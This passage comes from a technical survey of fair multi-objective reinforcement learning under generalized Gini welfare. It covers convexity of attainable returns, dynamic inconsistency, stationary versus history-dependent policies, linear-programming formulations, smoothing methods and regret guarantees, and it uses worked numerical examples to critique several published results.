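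The remedy is to optimise over mixtures of the set's members. For any attainable vector, some mixture is at least as good on every objective. Otherwise, a separating line or plane would give non-negative linear weights under which that vector beat every member, and the set would not cover those weights. Since the GGF never falls when a value rises, the best mixture of members is a GGF optimum. It needs at most as many members as there are objectives, and a small linear program finds their probabilities. The agent then uses these probabilities to draw one member at the start of each episode, which is acceptable only where the welfare of expected returns is the right measure.

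### Neural networks that cannot represent every policy

The convexity results assume that every stochastic policy is available. A neural network with limited capacity or limited inputs can represent only some of them, and the values of those policies need not form a convex set. Suppose that an agent chooses left or right twice. Two lefts give (10, 0), two rights give (0, 10), and a left and a right in either order give nothing. A policy that can distinguish the second choice from the first and recall what it did can choose at random once and then repeat itself, which is worth (5, 5). A network that cannot tell the situations apart has to use the same probability $p$ of going left both times. Its value is

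$$\big(10p^2,\ 10(1-p)^2\big),$$

which is only (2.5, 2.5) at $p=1/2$. Every such vector other than (10, 0) and (0, 10) lies behind the line between them and is unsupported. Linear weights never select (2.5, 2.5), but a GGF does once the weight on the better value is below 0.25. The limits of the network have brought back the situation with deterministic policies, even though this network can randomise.

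Papers on training often use "non-convex" to describe the objectives as functions of the policy's parameters, rather than the set of attainable values. *Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the objectives are typically non-convex in the network's parameters. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use weighted Chebyshev distances in the same setting to explore Pareto-stationary policies, from which no small change to the parameters improves all objectives at once to first order. Non-convexity in the parameters means that training may stop at a poor policy, but it does not imply that the set of attainable values is non-convex. For example, policies with a separate adjustable probability for every state and action have a convex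 set of attainable values, even though their objectives can be non-convex in the parameters.

It is usually hard to tell whether a large network's attainable set is convex, so a designer can't assume that some linear weights would reproduce the GGF optimum. Keeping several trained networks and drawing one at random for each episode makes the attainable set convex. In the left-right example, a network that always goes left and one that always goes right together average (5, 5), which neither could attain alone.

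## Randomisation, history and dynamic inconsistency

An expected return vector covers a whole episode, but an agent chooses one action at a time. With a single reward, most algorithms rely on the Bellman principle that the rest of an optimal plan is also the best plan from whatever state the agent has reached. An algorithm can therefore settle the last decision first and work backwards. This works because later actions don't change past rewards, and adding the same number to two totals doesn't change which is larger. With reward vectors, however, adding the same past rewards to two possible futures can change which has the higher GGF.

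### A plan that is best only from the start

Siddique and colleagues illustrated the problem in 2020 with a process that has two objectives, three states and no randomness. The agent can go Up or Down in each of the first two states, and it never leaves the third. The weights are 5/9 on the worse value and 4/9 on the better. From the first state, the best plan is to go Up twice, but for an agent that starts in the second state, Down is better.

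For example, this pattern occurs when the rewards are (9, 0) for Up and (3, 3) for Down in the first state, and (0, 18) for Up and (9, 9) for Down in the second. Either action leads to the next state, the third state gives no reward, and the discount factor is 0.5.

| Plan | Return from first state | GGF | Return from second state | GGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, Up | (9, 9) | **9** | (0, 18) | 8 |
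| Up, Down | (13.5, 4.5) | 8.5 | (9, 9) | **9** |
| Down, Up | (3, 12) | 7 | (0, 18) | 8 |
| Down, Down | (7.5, 7.5) | 7.5 | (9, 9) | **9** |

Going Up in the first state gives the first objective a head start of 9, and going Up again in the second state offsets it. A calculation that begins in the second state leaves out the head start, so the even split looks better. Random choices don't remove the conflict, because no policy has a total above 18 from either state, and a vector with that total scores at most 9.

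A dynamic programming algorithm, which works backwards, fixes Down in the second state, then picks Up in the first, and ends with a score of 8.5. The same happens to an agent that starts with the right plan but reconsiders after one step. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. Siddique and colleagues conclude that one cannot use dynamic programming directly.

Linear weights avoid the problem because $\lambda\cdot(r+\gamma v)=\lambda\cdot r+\gamma\,\lambda\cdot v$, so the past reward $r$ adds the same amount to every option. A GGF is additive only for vectors whose components have the same order, and (9, 0) and (0, 18) have opposite orders. For a fixed policy, each component of the return vector still obeys an ordinary Bellman equation, and the problem arises only in choosing between actions. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives Bellman-style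 equations for some criteria other than the discounted sum, such as the largest reward in an episode, but it combines a single stream of rewards over time and does not rank objectives.

Chance can cause inconsistency even when the agent has not yet collected any reward. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to state X or state Y. In X it can take (10, 0) or (4, 4), and in Y it can take (0, 10) or (4, 4). With weights (0.7, 0.3), the plan with the highest welfare of expected returns takes (10, 0) in X and (0, 10) in Y, which averages (5, 5) and scores 5. But once the agent is in X, (10, 0) scores 3 and (4, 4) scores 4. To carry out the plan, it has to take (10, 0) because of what it would have done in Y. Under expected welfare, (4, 4) is the better choice both before and after the toss, so this conflict does not arise.

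### Why stationary policies suffice for the welfare of expected returns

When the objective is the welfare of expected returns, the best policy does not need a memory of earlier rewards, even though the best action depends on them. Siddique and colleagues prove that the discounted problem always has an optimal stationary policy, though it may have to be stochastic.

The proof matches state-action frequencies, the same discounted counts $d(s,a)$ that Lu and colleagues use to prove convexity. Take any policy, with as much memory as one likes, and write $x(s)=\sum_a d(s,a)$ for its visits to $s$ and $p_0(s)$ for the probability of starting there. However the agent chooses its actions, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so

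$$x(s')=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Now define a stationary policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)=d(s,a)/x(s)$, and does anything at all in states the old policy never visits. Substituting $d(s,a)=x(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$ gives

$$x(s')=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s}x(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The visit frequencies under the new policy satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution when $\gamma<1$. The new policy therefore visits every state, and takes every action there, as often as the old one. Both policies then have the same expected return vector, and so the same GGF.

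In the three-state example, the stationary policy is to go Up in both states. This policy is optimal from the first state but still suboptimal from the second, because the lemma concerns a fixed starting distribution. The frequencies also don't show which rewards occur together in the same episode. This doesn't affect the welfare of expected returns, but it can change expected welfare.

Siddique and colleagues state a stronger result for the long-run average reward per step. They consider processes in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states it eventually leaves for good under every policy. In these processes, they state, some stationary policy is optimal and has the same average reward vector from every starting state. Rewards from a finite number of early steps don't affect the long-run average, and the agent can always reach the states where it wants to spend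 its time, so it has no reason to change its plan.

This lemma needs a small correction. Suppose there are two states. Staying in the first gives (1, 0), staying in the second gives (0, 1), and moving between them gives nothing. An agent that starts in the first state can toss a fair coin once to choose which state to stay in forever, for an expected average reward of (0.5, 0.5). No stationary policy achieves this. One that never leaves the first state gets (1, 0), one that leaves and never returns gets (0, 1), and one that keeps moving back and forth loses reward on each move. If it moves with probability 0.01 at each step, it gets (0.495, 0.495). Stationary policies can therefore get arbitrarily close to the optimum but not reach it, which is good enough for most purposes.

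The loss is large, however, if the agent cannot return from the second state, because every stationary policy then gets (1, 0) or (0, 1). This example contradicts Siddique and colleagues' result on stationary policies for average rewards, which they state for any process, although elsewhere in the paper they assume that the agent can return. The example does not affect the discounted result.

### The claim that history makes policies fairer

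In their 2026 paper on learning a set of fair policies, Siddique and colleagues argue that non-stationary policies, which may use the history of the episode, are fairer than stationary ones. The text of their proposition states that some non-stationary policy has a higher GGF than any stationary policy, but the formula states only that its GGF is at least as high. The weaker statement holds for any criterion, because a policy that may use the history need not use it.

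In an example from Siddique and colleagues, the agent has already collected (10, 0), and the weights are 0.8 for the smaller component and 0.2 for the larger. The agent can finish with a reward of (0, 10) or (5, 5). On the final reward alone, these score 2 and 5, so (5, 5) looks fairer. Over the whole episode, (0, 10) leads to (10, 10), which scores 10, while (5, 5) leads to (15, 5), which scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7. Siddique and colleagues conclude that the agent needs access to its accrued rewards.

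But a stationary policy that always takes (0, 10) in this state also ends with (10, 10). The example is a good reason to judge policies by their return from the start of the episode, but the agent doesn't need memory here because the accrued reward is the same every time. The published proof makes the same mistake in the general case by assuming that a stationary policy chooses actions only by the welfare of later rewards. Stationarity limits the information an agent can use when it acts, but the designer can still evaluate the policy by any criterion.

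Memory can matter when different pasts lead to the same state. Suppose the agent arrives having collected either (10, 0) or (0, 10), each with probability one half, and can then collect either (10, 0) or (0, 10) to finish. The weights are still 0.8 and 0.2.

| Final choice | Possible returns | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (0, 10) | (10, 10) or (0, 20) | 7 | 7 |
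| Either, by a fair coin | (10, 10), (20, 0) or (0, 20) | 10 | 7 |
| Whichever balances the past | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |

By the matching argument, a policy that flips a fair coin achieves the same welfare of expected returns as one that uses memory. Memory helps under this criterion only if policies must be deterministic. Under expected welfare, an agent with memory scores 10, while every stationary policy scores 7 because half of its episodes end in (20, 0) or (0, 20), whatever probabilities it uses.

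This resolves most of the conflict between the 2020 lemma and the 2026 claim. The objective in both papers is the welfare of expected returns, and the lemma shows that history-dependent policies cannot do better than stochastic stationary ones on that criterion. The claim can still hold for deterministic policies, and two of the three algorithms in the 2026 paper choose actions deterministically. It can also hold for expected welfare, but that is not the 2026 paper's objective.

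In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare, and one of their examples makes the advantage of memory as large as possible. First, one of $n$ users, chosen at random, receives one unit. The agent then reaches the same state whichever user received the unit, picks one user to leave out, and gives one unit to each of the others. An agent with memory leaves out the user who already has a unit, so everyone ends with 1. A stationary policy leaves out the right user with probability $1/n$, and otherwise someone ends with 0.

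Fan and colleagues use the geometric mean form of Nash welfare, which is 0 whenever any user has 0. A stationary policy therefore has an expected welfare of only $1/n$, compared with 1 for a policy with memory. Leaving out the wrong user lowers the GGF less, by only $w_1-w_n$. For ten users and halving weights, stationary policies have an expected GGF of about 0.55, compared with 0.1 for the geometric mean. If the agent leaves out a user uniformly at random, every user's expected return is 1, so a stationary policy maximises the welfare of expected returns under both functions.

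### Adding the accrued rewards to the state

An agent that maximises expected welfare can use ordinary algorithms if its state includes the rewards so far. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in August 2026, builds on this idea. Let $C_t$ be the sum of the reward vectors up to step $t$, with $C_0=0$. The agent chooses its next action from the pair of the current state and $C_t$. It no longer receives a reward vector but a single number, the change in welfare during the step:

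$$\tilde r_t=\phi(C_t)-\phi(C_{t-1}).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde r_t=\big(\phi(C_1)-\phi(C_0)\big)+\dots+\big(\phi(C_T)-\phi(C_{T-1})\big)=\phi(C_T)-\phi(0).$$

Without discounting, $C_T$ is the episode's return vector $G$, and $\phi(0)=0$ for a GGF. The average of this sum over episodes is therefore $\mathbb{E}[\phi(G)]$, the expected welfare. In the 2026 example, the accrued reward (10, 0) has welfare 2. Finishing with (0, 10) then adds 8, while finishing with (5, 5) adds 5, so an ordinary algorithm picks (0, 10).

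With discounting, $C_t$ adds up the discounted reward vectors, the state also includes the current discount, and the changes in welfare must not be discounted a second time. Otherwise the intermediate values no longer cancel, and the agent also gets credit for welfare along the way. (The formula for training the paper's value network includes a discount factor, which has to be 1 for the proof to apply.)

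Including the accrued rewards in the state greatly increases the number of states. If a traffic light lets one car through at each step on one of four roads, 176,851 accrued vectors are possible after 100 steps. A table would need an entry for each vector in every traffic state, so in practice a neural network has to generalise between them.

The larger state does not solve the problem that the August 2026 paper poses. The paper rejects expected welfare and names the welfare of expected returns as its target, but its theorem contains expected welfare, $\mathbb{E}[\phi(G)]$, and the accompanying text treats the two as equivalent. In the example with states X and Y, an agent trained on the changes in welfare takes (4, 4) both times and scores 4 on the paper's stated target, although 5 is achievable. Including accrued rewards in the state does not help there, because the agent has none when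 it chooses.

Jensen's inequality relates the two quantities. For a GGF, the proof takes one line. Let $\lambda$ be the least favourable assignment of the weights for the expected return vector. No episode's GGF can exceed its weighted sum under $\lambda$, and averaging over episodes gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(G)]\le\mathbb{E}[\lambda\cdot G]=\lambda\cdot\mathbb{E}[G]=\phi(\mathbb{E}[G]).$$

An agent that reaches an expected welfare of 4 thus has a welfare of expected returns of at least 4. But the policy that maximises the lower bound need not maximise the target. The two quantities are equal if the objectives have the same order in every episode, for example if the same road always comes last. With two objectives, write $D$ for the difference between the two returns in an episode. The gap is then

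$$\phi(\mathbb{E}[G])-\mathbb{E}[\phi(G)]=\frac{w_1-w_2}{2}\,\big(\mathbb{E}|D|-|\mathbb{E}D|\big),$$

so it grows with the inequality that changes direction between episodes.

### The case for each average

Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because it exposes policies that are unfair in every episode. It also gives the agent a consistent plan once the state includes the accrued rewards. The agent never has to take a lopsided reward because of what would have happened after a different coin toss, which would be hard to justify to the people affected.

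The main argument for the welfare of expected returns concerns lotteries. With weights (0.7, 0.3), the policy that returns (10, 0) or (0, 10) by a fair coin has an expected welfare of 3, the same as one that always returns (10, 0). But the welfare of expected returns is 5 for the first policy and 3 for the second. Anyone who thinks a fair lottery treats the two users better than always favouring one of them cannot rely on expected welfare alone.

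The strength of this argument depends on what counts as an episode. If each toss is a separate episode, the coin has lower expected welfare than a policy that always gives (4, 4). If an episode consists of two or three tosses and the designer scores the average return per toss, the policies tie at 4. The coin's expected welfare rises to 4.25 with four tosses and about 4.84 with a hundred, close to its welfare of expected returns of 5. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys desserts for a household whose members have different favourites. Taking turns counts as unfair if the agent's episodes last a week and fair if they last a year. A designer who chooses expected welfare therefore also has to decide over what period people should be able to expect balance.

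The Nash welfare of expected returns is easier to maximise than expected Nash welfare. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, meaning that even approximating the maximum to within some constant factor is NP-hard. In their proof, an agent sees indivisible items one after another and gives each to one of several users, who receives a reward equal to the item's value to them. Policies then correspond to allocations of the items, and earlier work had shown that finding an allocation with nearly maximal Nash welfare is hard. The result holds even in deterministic environments. Under the Nash welfare of expected returns, giving an item to either of two users with equal probability is equivalent to splitting it equally between them, and Fan and colleagues note that a stochastic policy that maximises this criterion can be computed efficiently.

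The same construction makes exact optimisation of an expected GGF hard. If each item is worth the same to both users, the GGF of an allocation is half the total value minus $(w_1-w_2)/2$ times the gap between their shares. The best policy splits the value evenly whenever an even split exists, and deciding whether one exists is the partition problem, which is NP-complete. Adding the accrued rewards to the state does not avoid this difficulty, because the number of possible accrued vectors can double with every item. Good approximations may still be easy to find. By contrast, tossing a fair coin for each item maximises the welfare of expected returns.

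## Exact optimisation and guarantees for learning

Maximising the welfare of expected returns avoids this hardness. If the designer knows the transition probabilities and rewards, a single linear programme finds a policy with the highest GGF. A linear programme maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software routinely solves large ones.

### The optimum as a linear programme

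The main variables are the discounted state-action frequencies $d(s,a)$, which are non-negative and satisfy the balance equations

$$\sum_a d(s',a)-\gamma\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)=p_0(s').$$

Each expected return $J_i=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)$ is linear in these variables. The GGF is not, because it sorts the returns. But it is a weighted sum of Lorenz components, and each of these is the solution of a small maximisation over a threshold $t$:

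$$L_k(v)=\max_t\Big[k\,t-\sum_i\max(0,\,t-v_i)\Big].$$

For $v=(6,5,3)$ and $k=2$, the expression equals 8 − 1 = 7 at a threshold of 4, 10 − 2 = 8 at a threshold of 5, and 14 − (1 + 2 + 4) = 7 at a threshold of 7. The maximum, 8, is the sum of the two lowest values. Raising the threshold by one unit adds $k$ and subtracts 1 for each value below it, so the expression stops rising once $k$ values lie below the threshold.

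Ogryczak and Śliwiński, in *On solving linear programs with the ordered weighted averaging objective*, used such variables to write OWA problems without any sorting. Applied to a decision process, their programme is

$$\max\ \sum_{k=1}^{n}(w_k-w_{k+1})\Big(k\,t_k-\sum_{i=1}^{n}b_{ik}\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad b_{ik}\ge t_k-J_i,\quad b_{ik}\ge 0,$$

together with the balance equations, and with $w_{n+1}=0$ as before. The variable $b_{ik}$ is the shortfall of objective $i$ below threshold $t_k$. The sorting thus costs $n$ thresholds, $n^2$ shortfalls and $n^2$ inequalities. Four roads need 20 extra variables, which hardly matter beside the 4,000 frequencies of a process with 1,000 states and four actions. Writing one inequality for each permutation of the weights would take only 24 inequalities for four objectives, but about $9\times10^{157}$ for a hundred.

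The programme works only if the weights never increase from worst to best. For example, the rule that selects the second-lowest of four values has weights (0, 1, 0, 0), so the coefficient for $k=1$ is −1. The shortfalls $b_{i1}$ then add to the objective instead of reducing it, and since they have no upper bound, the programme has no maximum. Rules whose weights increase at any point need binary variables to record the order of the objectives, which makes the problem much harder.

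A case with two objectives can be solved by hand. There is one state, and the discount factor is 0.9. "Continue" gives (1, 0) and returns to the same state, while "stop" gives (0, 20) and ends the episode. Write $c$ and $s$ for their frequencies. The balance equation is $c+s=1+0.9c$, so $s=1-0.1c$, and the expected return vector is $(c,\ 20-2c)$. With weights (0.7, 0.3), the programme reduces to

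$$\max\ 0.4\,t+0.3\,(J_1+J_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\le J_1,\ t\le J_2,$$

because the minimum needs no shortfalls and the total needs no threshold. As long as $c$ is the lower value, the score is $6+0.1c$ and rises with $c$. Once $20-2c$ is lower, the score is $14-1.1c$ and falls. The two values meet at $c=20/3$, where both returns and the score are 6.67. The frequency of stopping is then 1/3, so the policy continues with probability $\tfrac{20}{3}/7=20/21$.

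The solver also returns a multiplier for each inequality, which measures how much relaxing it by one unit would raise the score. Here the multipliers are 11/30 for $t\le J_1$ and 1/30 for $t\le J_2$. Adding each return's coefficient of 0.3 in the objective gives 2/3 and 1/3, so solving the programme gives the linear weights under which this policy is optimal.

Ogryczak, Perny and Weng (2011), in *On Minimizing Ordered Weighted Regrets in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, applied this kind of programme to sequential decisions because the Bellman principle fails for their criterion, the ordered weighted regret. In *A Compromise Programming Approach to Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013), they tested a linear programme on navigation by an autonomous agent and on inventory management.

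### When the policy must be deterministic

The optimum usually involves some randomisation, but a counting argument for linear programmes shows that some optimal policy randomises in at most $n-1$ states, where $n$ is the number of objectives.

The problem becomes much harder if the designer allows only deterministic policies. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* handles this case by adding a variable $z_{sa}$ for each state-action pair. Each variable is either 0 or 1, at most one of them is 1 in each state, and $(1-\gamma)\,d(s,a)\le z_{sa}$. This inequality forces the frequencies of all actions except the chosen one to 0. It does not restrict the chosen action, because no frequency can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. Solvers exist for such mixed-integer programmes, but their running time can grow exponentially. Even deciding whether some deterministic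 policy Pareto-dominates a given vector is NP-hard.

Listing the efficient deterministic policies first does not solve this problem, because the list can omit the deterministic policy with the highest GGF. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, give an algorithm that lists all the efficient deterministic policies of a process with a fixed number of steps, and they test it on an engineering application. A solution of a linear programme is efficient if no other feasible solution dominates it, and the feasible solutions here include randomised policies. In the earlier example with deterministic policies worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the list would therefore omit (4, 4), which has the highest GGF of the three.

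### Approximating the Lorenz-optimal set

A designer who has not settled on weights may want a short list of policies that is nearly as good as the whole Lorenz-optimal set. Perny and colleagues define "nearly as good" with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A list is an $\varepsilon$-covering if, for every vector in the full set, some vector on the list, multiplied by $1+\varepsilon$, is at least as high on every component.

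Small coverings exist because a grid with proportional spacing has few cells. The range from 1 to 1,000 can be divided into 73 intervals, each with an upper end at most 1.1 times its lower end. Keeping one vector from each occupied cell gives a covering with $\varepsilon=0.1$, which has at most 73² = 5,329 members for two objectives. For five objectives the bound exceeds two billion, so the method suits problems with few objectives.

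For the Lorenz set, the grid divides Lorenz vectors instead of return vectors. The threshold form is linear, so one linear programme can check whether any stochastic policy reaches a given grid corner. Perny and colleagues base their general method on linear programming, and for two objectives they add a greedy algorithm that finds the smallest covering.

With a tolerance of 10%, two of the 512 Lorenz-optimal vectors $(x,\,3072-2x)$ in their hard case are enough to cover the rest. The vector (511, 2050) covers those with $x \ge 255$, and (231, 2610) covers those with smaller $x$.

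A covering of Lorenz vectors also bounds the loss for any GGF the designer chooses later. A GGF is a non-negative combination of Lorenz components, so when values are non-negative, the best policy in the covering scores at least $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ times the best score in the full set. For example, with weights (0.6, 0.4), the best of the 512 vectors is (0, 3072), which scores 1,229, while (231, 2610) scores 1,183.

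### A game against an adversary who assigns the weights

The permutation form leads to a different family of algorithms. Suppose the agent chooses a policy and an adversary then assigns the $n$ weights to the objectives to minimise the score. There are $n!$ possible assignments, but the adversary can find the best one by sorting the objectives and giving larger weights to lower values.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, solve the linear programme with one inequality per permutation by the ellipsoid method, which needs only a routine that finds a violated inequality if one exists. Their routine does this by sorting, but the appendix mistakenly sorts from the highest value to the lowest, and so tests the inequality that is easiest to satisfy. A candidate with returns (10, 0) and a claimed score of 5 would pass, because the weights (0.7, 0.3) applied in that order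 give 7, although its GGF is 3. Sorting from the lowest value to the highest corrects the routine.

One could also try to solve the game by calling an ordinary reinforcement learning solver repeatedly. In each round, the adversary sorts the current average returns and gives the larger weights to the lower ones, the solver finds the best policy for those linear weights, and the new policy joins the average. This alternation can fail. Suppose the available policies are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), with GGF weights (0.7, 0.3). Whichever objective has the weight of 0.7, the policy worth 10 on that objective scores 7, while (6, 6) scores 6. The solver therefore never returns (6, 6), and the average settles near (5, 5), which has a lower GGF than (6, 6).

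The adversary can avoid this by shifting the weights gradually, moving weight away from objectives with high returns while keeping the weights an average of the permutations. In the example, the first objective starts with a weight of 0.7, and the step size is 0.012. The solver returns (10, 0) twice, which lowers that weight to 0.64 and then 0.58. Now (6, 6) has the highest weighted sum, and the weights stop moving because both objectives get the same return. After 100 rounds, the average return vector is (6.08, 5.88), with a GGF of 5.94.

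The general guarantee has a short proof. Let $\lambda_t$ be the weights in round $t$, $v_t$ the return vector of the solver's policy, $\bar v$ the average over $T$ rounds and $v^*$ a GGF optimum. Each $v_t$ is the best reply to $\lambda_t$, and no admissible weights can push $v^*$ below its GGF, so

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t\cdot v_t\ \ge\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t\cdot v^*\ \ge\ \mathrm{GGF}_w(v^*).$$

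Gradual steps of a size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ ensure that the adversary does almost as well as with the best fixed weights in hindsight:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t\cdot v_t\ \le\ \min_{\lambda}\lambda\cdot\bar v+\frac{C}{\sqrt T}=\mathrm{GGF}_w(\bar v)+\frac{C}{\sqrt T}.$$

The GGF of the average is therefore within $C/\sqrt T$ of the optimum, where $C$ depends on the size of the returns and on how far apart the weights are. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds, and each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. The guarantee applies to the average, not the last policy, so the agent has to draw one of the $T$ policies at the start of each episode or use the policy that matches their average frequencies.

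Subgradient methods change the policy itself in small steps. At each step the algorithm sorts the objectives, assigns the weights, and moves the frequencies in the direction that increases the weighted sum. In the example, when a mixture's returns stay close to equal, the algorithm assigns the weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) about equally often. The three policies score 7, 3 and 6 under the first weights and 3, 7 and 6 under the second. Over one step with each, (6, 6) scores a total of 12 and the other two score 10, so its share of the mixture grows. However, a step can lead outside the set of valid frequencies, and finding the nearest valid point may take a lot of computation.

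### Smoothing the sort

In *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings*, Do and Usunier study recommender systems in which a policy gives the probability that each user sees each item in each position. With 15,000 users and 15,000 items, a policy contains 3.4 trillion numbers, too many for the linear programme or for repeated projections. They instead use the Frank–Wolfe method, which finds the best policy for the current linear weights and mixes it into the running average with a share of $2/(t+2)$ at step $t$. Finding this policy requires sorting the items only once per user.

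On its own, this is the alternation that fails with (6, 6). The weights jump from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7) as soon as the order of the objectives changes, and no intermediate weights ever occur. Do and Usunier therefore replace the GGF with a smooth approximation called its Moreau envelope:

$$\phi_\beta(v)=\max_u\Big[\mathrm{GGF}_w(u)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\|u-v\|^2\Big].$$

It exceeds the GGF by at most $\beta\|w\|^2/2$, so a smaller $\beta$ gives a closer but less smooth approximation. The gradient of the envelope gives the new linear weights. It is the point nearest to $-v/\beta$ in the permutahedron, the set that contains all the permutations of the GGF weights and their averages. For two objectives and the weights (0.7, 0.3), the first objective's weight is

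$$\frac12+\frac{v_2-v_1}{2\beta},$$

cut off at 0.3 and 0.7. With $\beta=10$, the values (4, 6) lead to weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the values (5, 5) lead to equal weights, under which the solver does return (6, 6).

With more objectives, the algorithm finds the nearest point by sorting and then pooling. For example, with values (3, 5, 6), weights (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) and $\beta=10$, subtracting the weights from $-v/\beta=(-0.3,-0.5,-0.6)$ gives (−0.871, −0.786, −0.743). These differences must not increase from left to right, so the algorithm replaces neighbours that break this order with their average, which here turns all three into −0.8. Subtracting −0.8 from each entry of $-v/\beta$ gives the smoothed weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With $\beta=1$, the differences are already in order, and the result is the original weights. For $n$ objectives, the algorithm takes on the order of $n\log n$ operations.

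The algorithm lowers $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, and its error after $T$ steps is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt T$. For objectives that are already smooth, the error of Frank–Wolfe falls faster, at a rate of $1/T$. The difference is noticeable in the number of steps Do and Usunier ran. On data from the music service Last.fm, with about 2,000 users and 2,500 artists, they ran 5,000 steps for the GGF and 1,000 for smooth alternatives. On film ratings from MovieLens, with 15,000 users and items, they ran 50,000 and 5,000.

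On Last.fm, the GGF gave better trade-offs between users' total utility and the Gini index of item exposure than two earlier methods, one of which penalises the standard deviation of exposure. This is mainly a check on the optimiser, since the evaluation used the quantities that the GGF was set to optimise, as Do and Usunier acknowledge. Their comparison with unsmoothed weights is more informative. Without smoothing, the method stalled below the optimum on Last.fm, so stalling is a practical risk. It does not occur in every problem, since the unsmoothed method reached the optimum on MovieLens, though more slowly than the smoothed version with a well-chosen initial $\beta$.

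*End-to-End Learning for Fair Multiobjective Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2024) uses the same smoothed routine to solve the ranking problem inside a system that learns to rank. The method would carry over to a Markov decision process, where each step would solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the smoothed weights as linear weights.

### Sorting noisy estimates

The methods so far use exact returns. A learning agent has only estimates, and sorting them introduces a bias. Suppose two objectives are truly worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently. With weights (0.7, 0.3), the possible estimates lead to these scores:

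| Estimates | Probability | Estimated GGF |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/4 | 1 |
| (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 1/2 | −0.4 |
| (−1, −1) | 1/4 | −1 |

The average estimated GGF is −0.2, but the true GGF is 0. Each objective's estimate is correct on average, but the largest weight always goes to the lower one. The agent may then prefer a policy that reliably gives (−0.1, −0.1), even though that policy's true GGF is lower.

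This bias is the same as the gap between expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns, with noisy estimates in place of episode returns. If the true values were 0 and 5, noise of ±1 could not change their order and there would be no bias. The bias is largest when the objectives are equal, and a GGF often leads the agent there. Averaging 100 estimates before sorting reduces the bias in the example to about −0.02, because the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates. Sorting each sample and then averaging the scores does not reduce the bias, however many samples there are.

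### Bandits under the generalized Gini index

*Multi-objective Bandits* proves that an agent can learn despite this bias when the state never changes. In each round the agent chooses one of $K$ options and observes a vector of $D$ costs between 0 and 1, drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution for that option. The regret is the generalized Gini index of the average cost vector minus the lowest index that any mixture of options could achieve under the true mean costs.

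The algorithm keeps a probability for each option. After every round it updates its estimates of the mean costs, takes a subgradient step on the estimated index, and projects the probabilities so that none falls below a minimum. This minimum shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. With five options and a confidence parameter $\delta=0.05$, each option still has a probability of at least about 1% after 10,000 rounds. Without this forced exploration, an option that looked bad early on by chance might never be tried again. The algorithm often chooses the options that belong in the best mixture, so its estimates of their costs become accurate. Its estimates for the other options remain rough, but these errors do little harm because those options have little weight in the mixture.

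The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for any large enough number of rounds $T$, the index for the average of the probabilities exceeds the optimum by at most

$$2L\sqrt{\frac{6D\,\ln^3(8DKT^2/\delta)}{T}},$$

where $L$ measures how strongly the index reacts to changes in the costs. The regret for the costs actually incurred has the same rate. Apart from logarithms, no algorithm can improve on $1/\sqrt T$ in the worst case, because ordinary bandits with a single cost are a special case.

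The bound's constants are large. With five options, five objectives, weights that halve at each rank and sum to one (so $L$ is about 0.6) and $\delta=0.05$, the bound drops below 1 only after more than two million rounds. Until then it is uninformative, because costs lie between 0 and 1 and regret therefore cannot exceed 1. The proof also requires $T$ to be "large enough", meaning above a threshold that depends on how steeply the index rises away from the optimum. In the same example, the formula for this threshold gives more than $10^{15}$ rounds even if that slope is 1. The abstract calls the rate distribution-free, but the number of rounds needed for the bound to apply depends on the distributions.

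The experimental results were much more favourable than this. Busa-Fekete and colleagues generated random problems with 5 or 20 options and 5 or 10 objectives, and the average regret over 100 runs approached zero. A second algorithm, which solves the linear programme with the current estimates in every round, did better in roughly the first 5,000 rounds of the harder problems but needed far more computation. In a simulated battery control problem with 12 objectives, both algorithms learned mixtures of control strategies that were much better than any single strategy.

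### Guarantees for episodic reinforcement learning

Mandal and Gan extend such guarantees to processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their main analysis assumes the agent knows the reward functions but not the transition probabilities, and an appendix extends it to unknown rewards.

The algorithm is optimistic. It keeps a set of transition probabilities consistent with the data so far. Before each episode, it finds the policy and the member of this set that together give the highest welfare, and then follows that policy. The agent incurs regret only when the policy does worse than predicted, and in that case it learns something about the transitions and the set shrinks.

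Regret here is the sum, over $T$ episodes, of the difference between the best welfare and the welfare of the policy used. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

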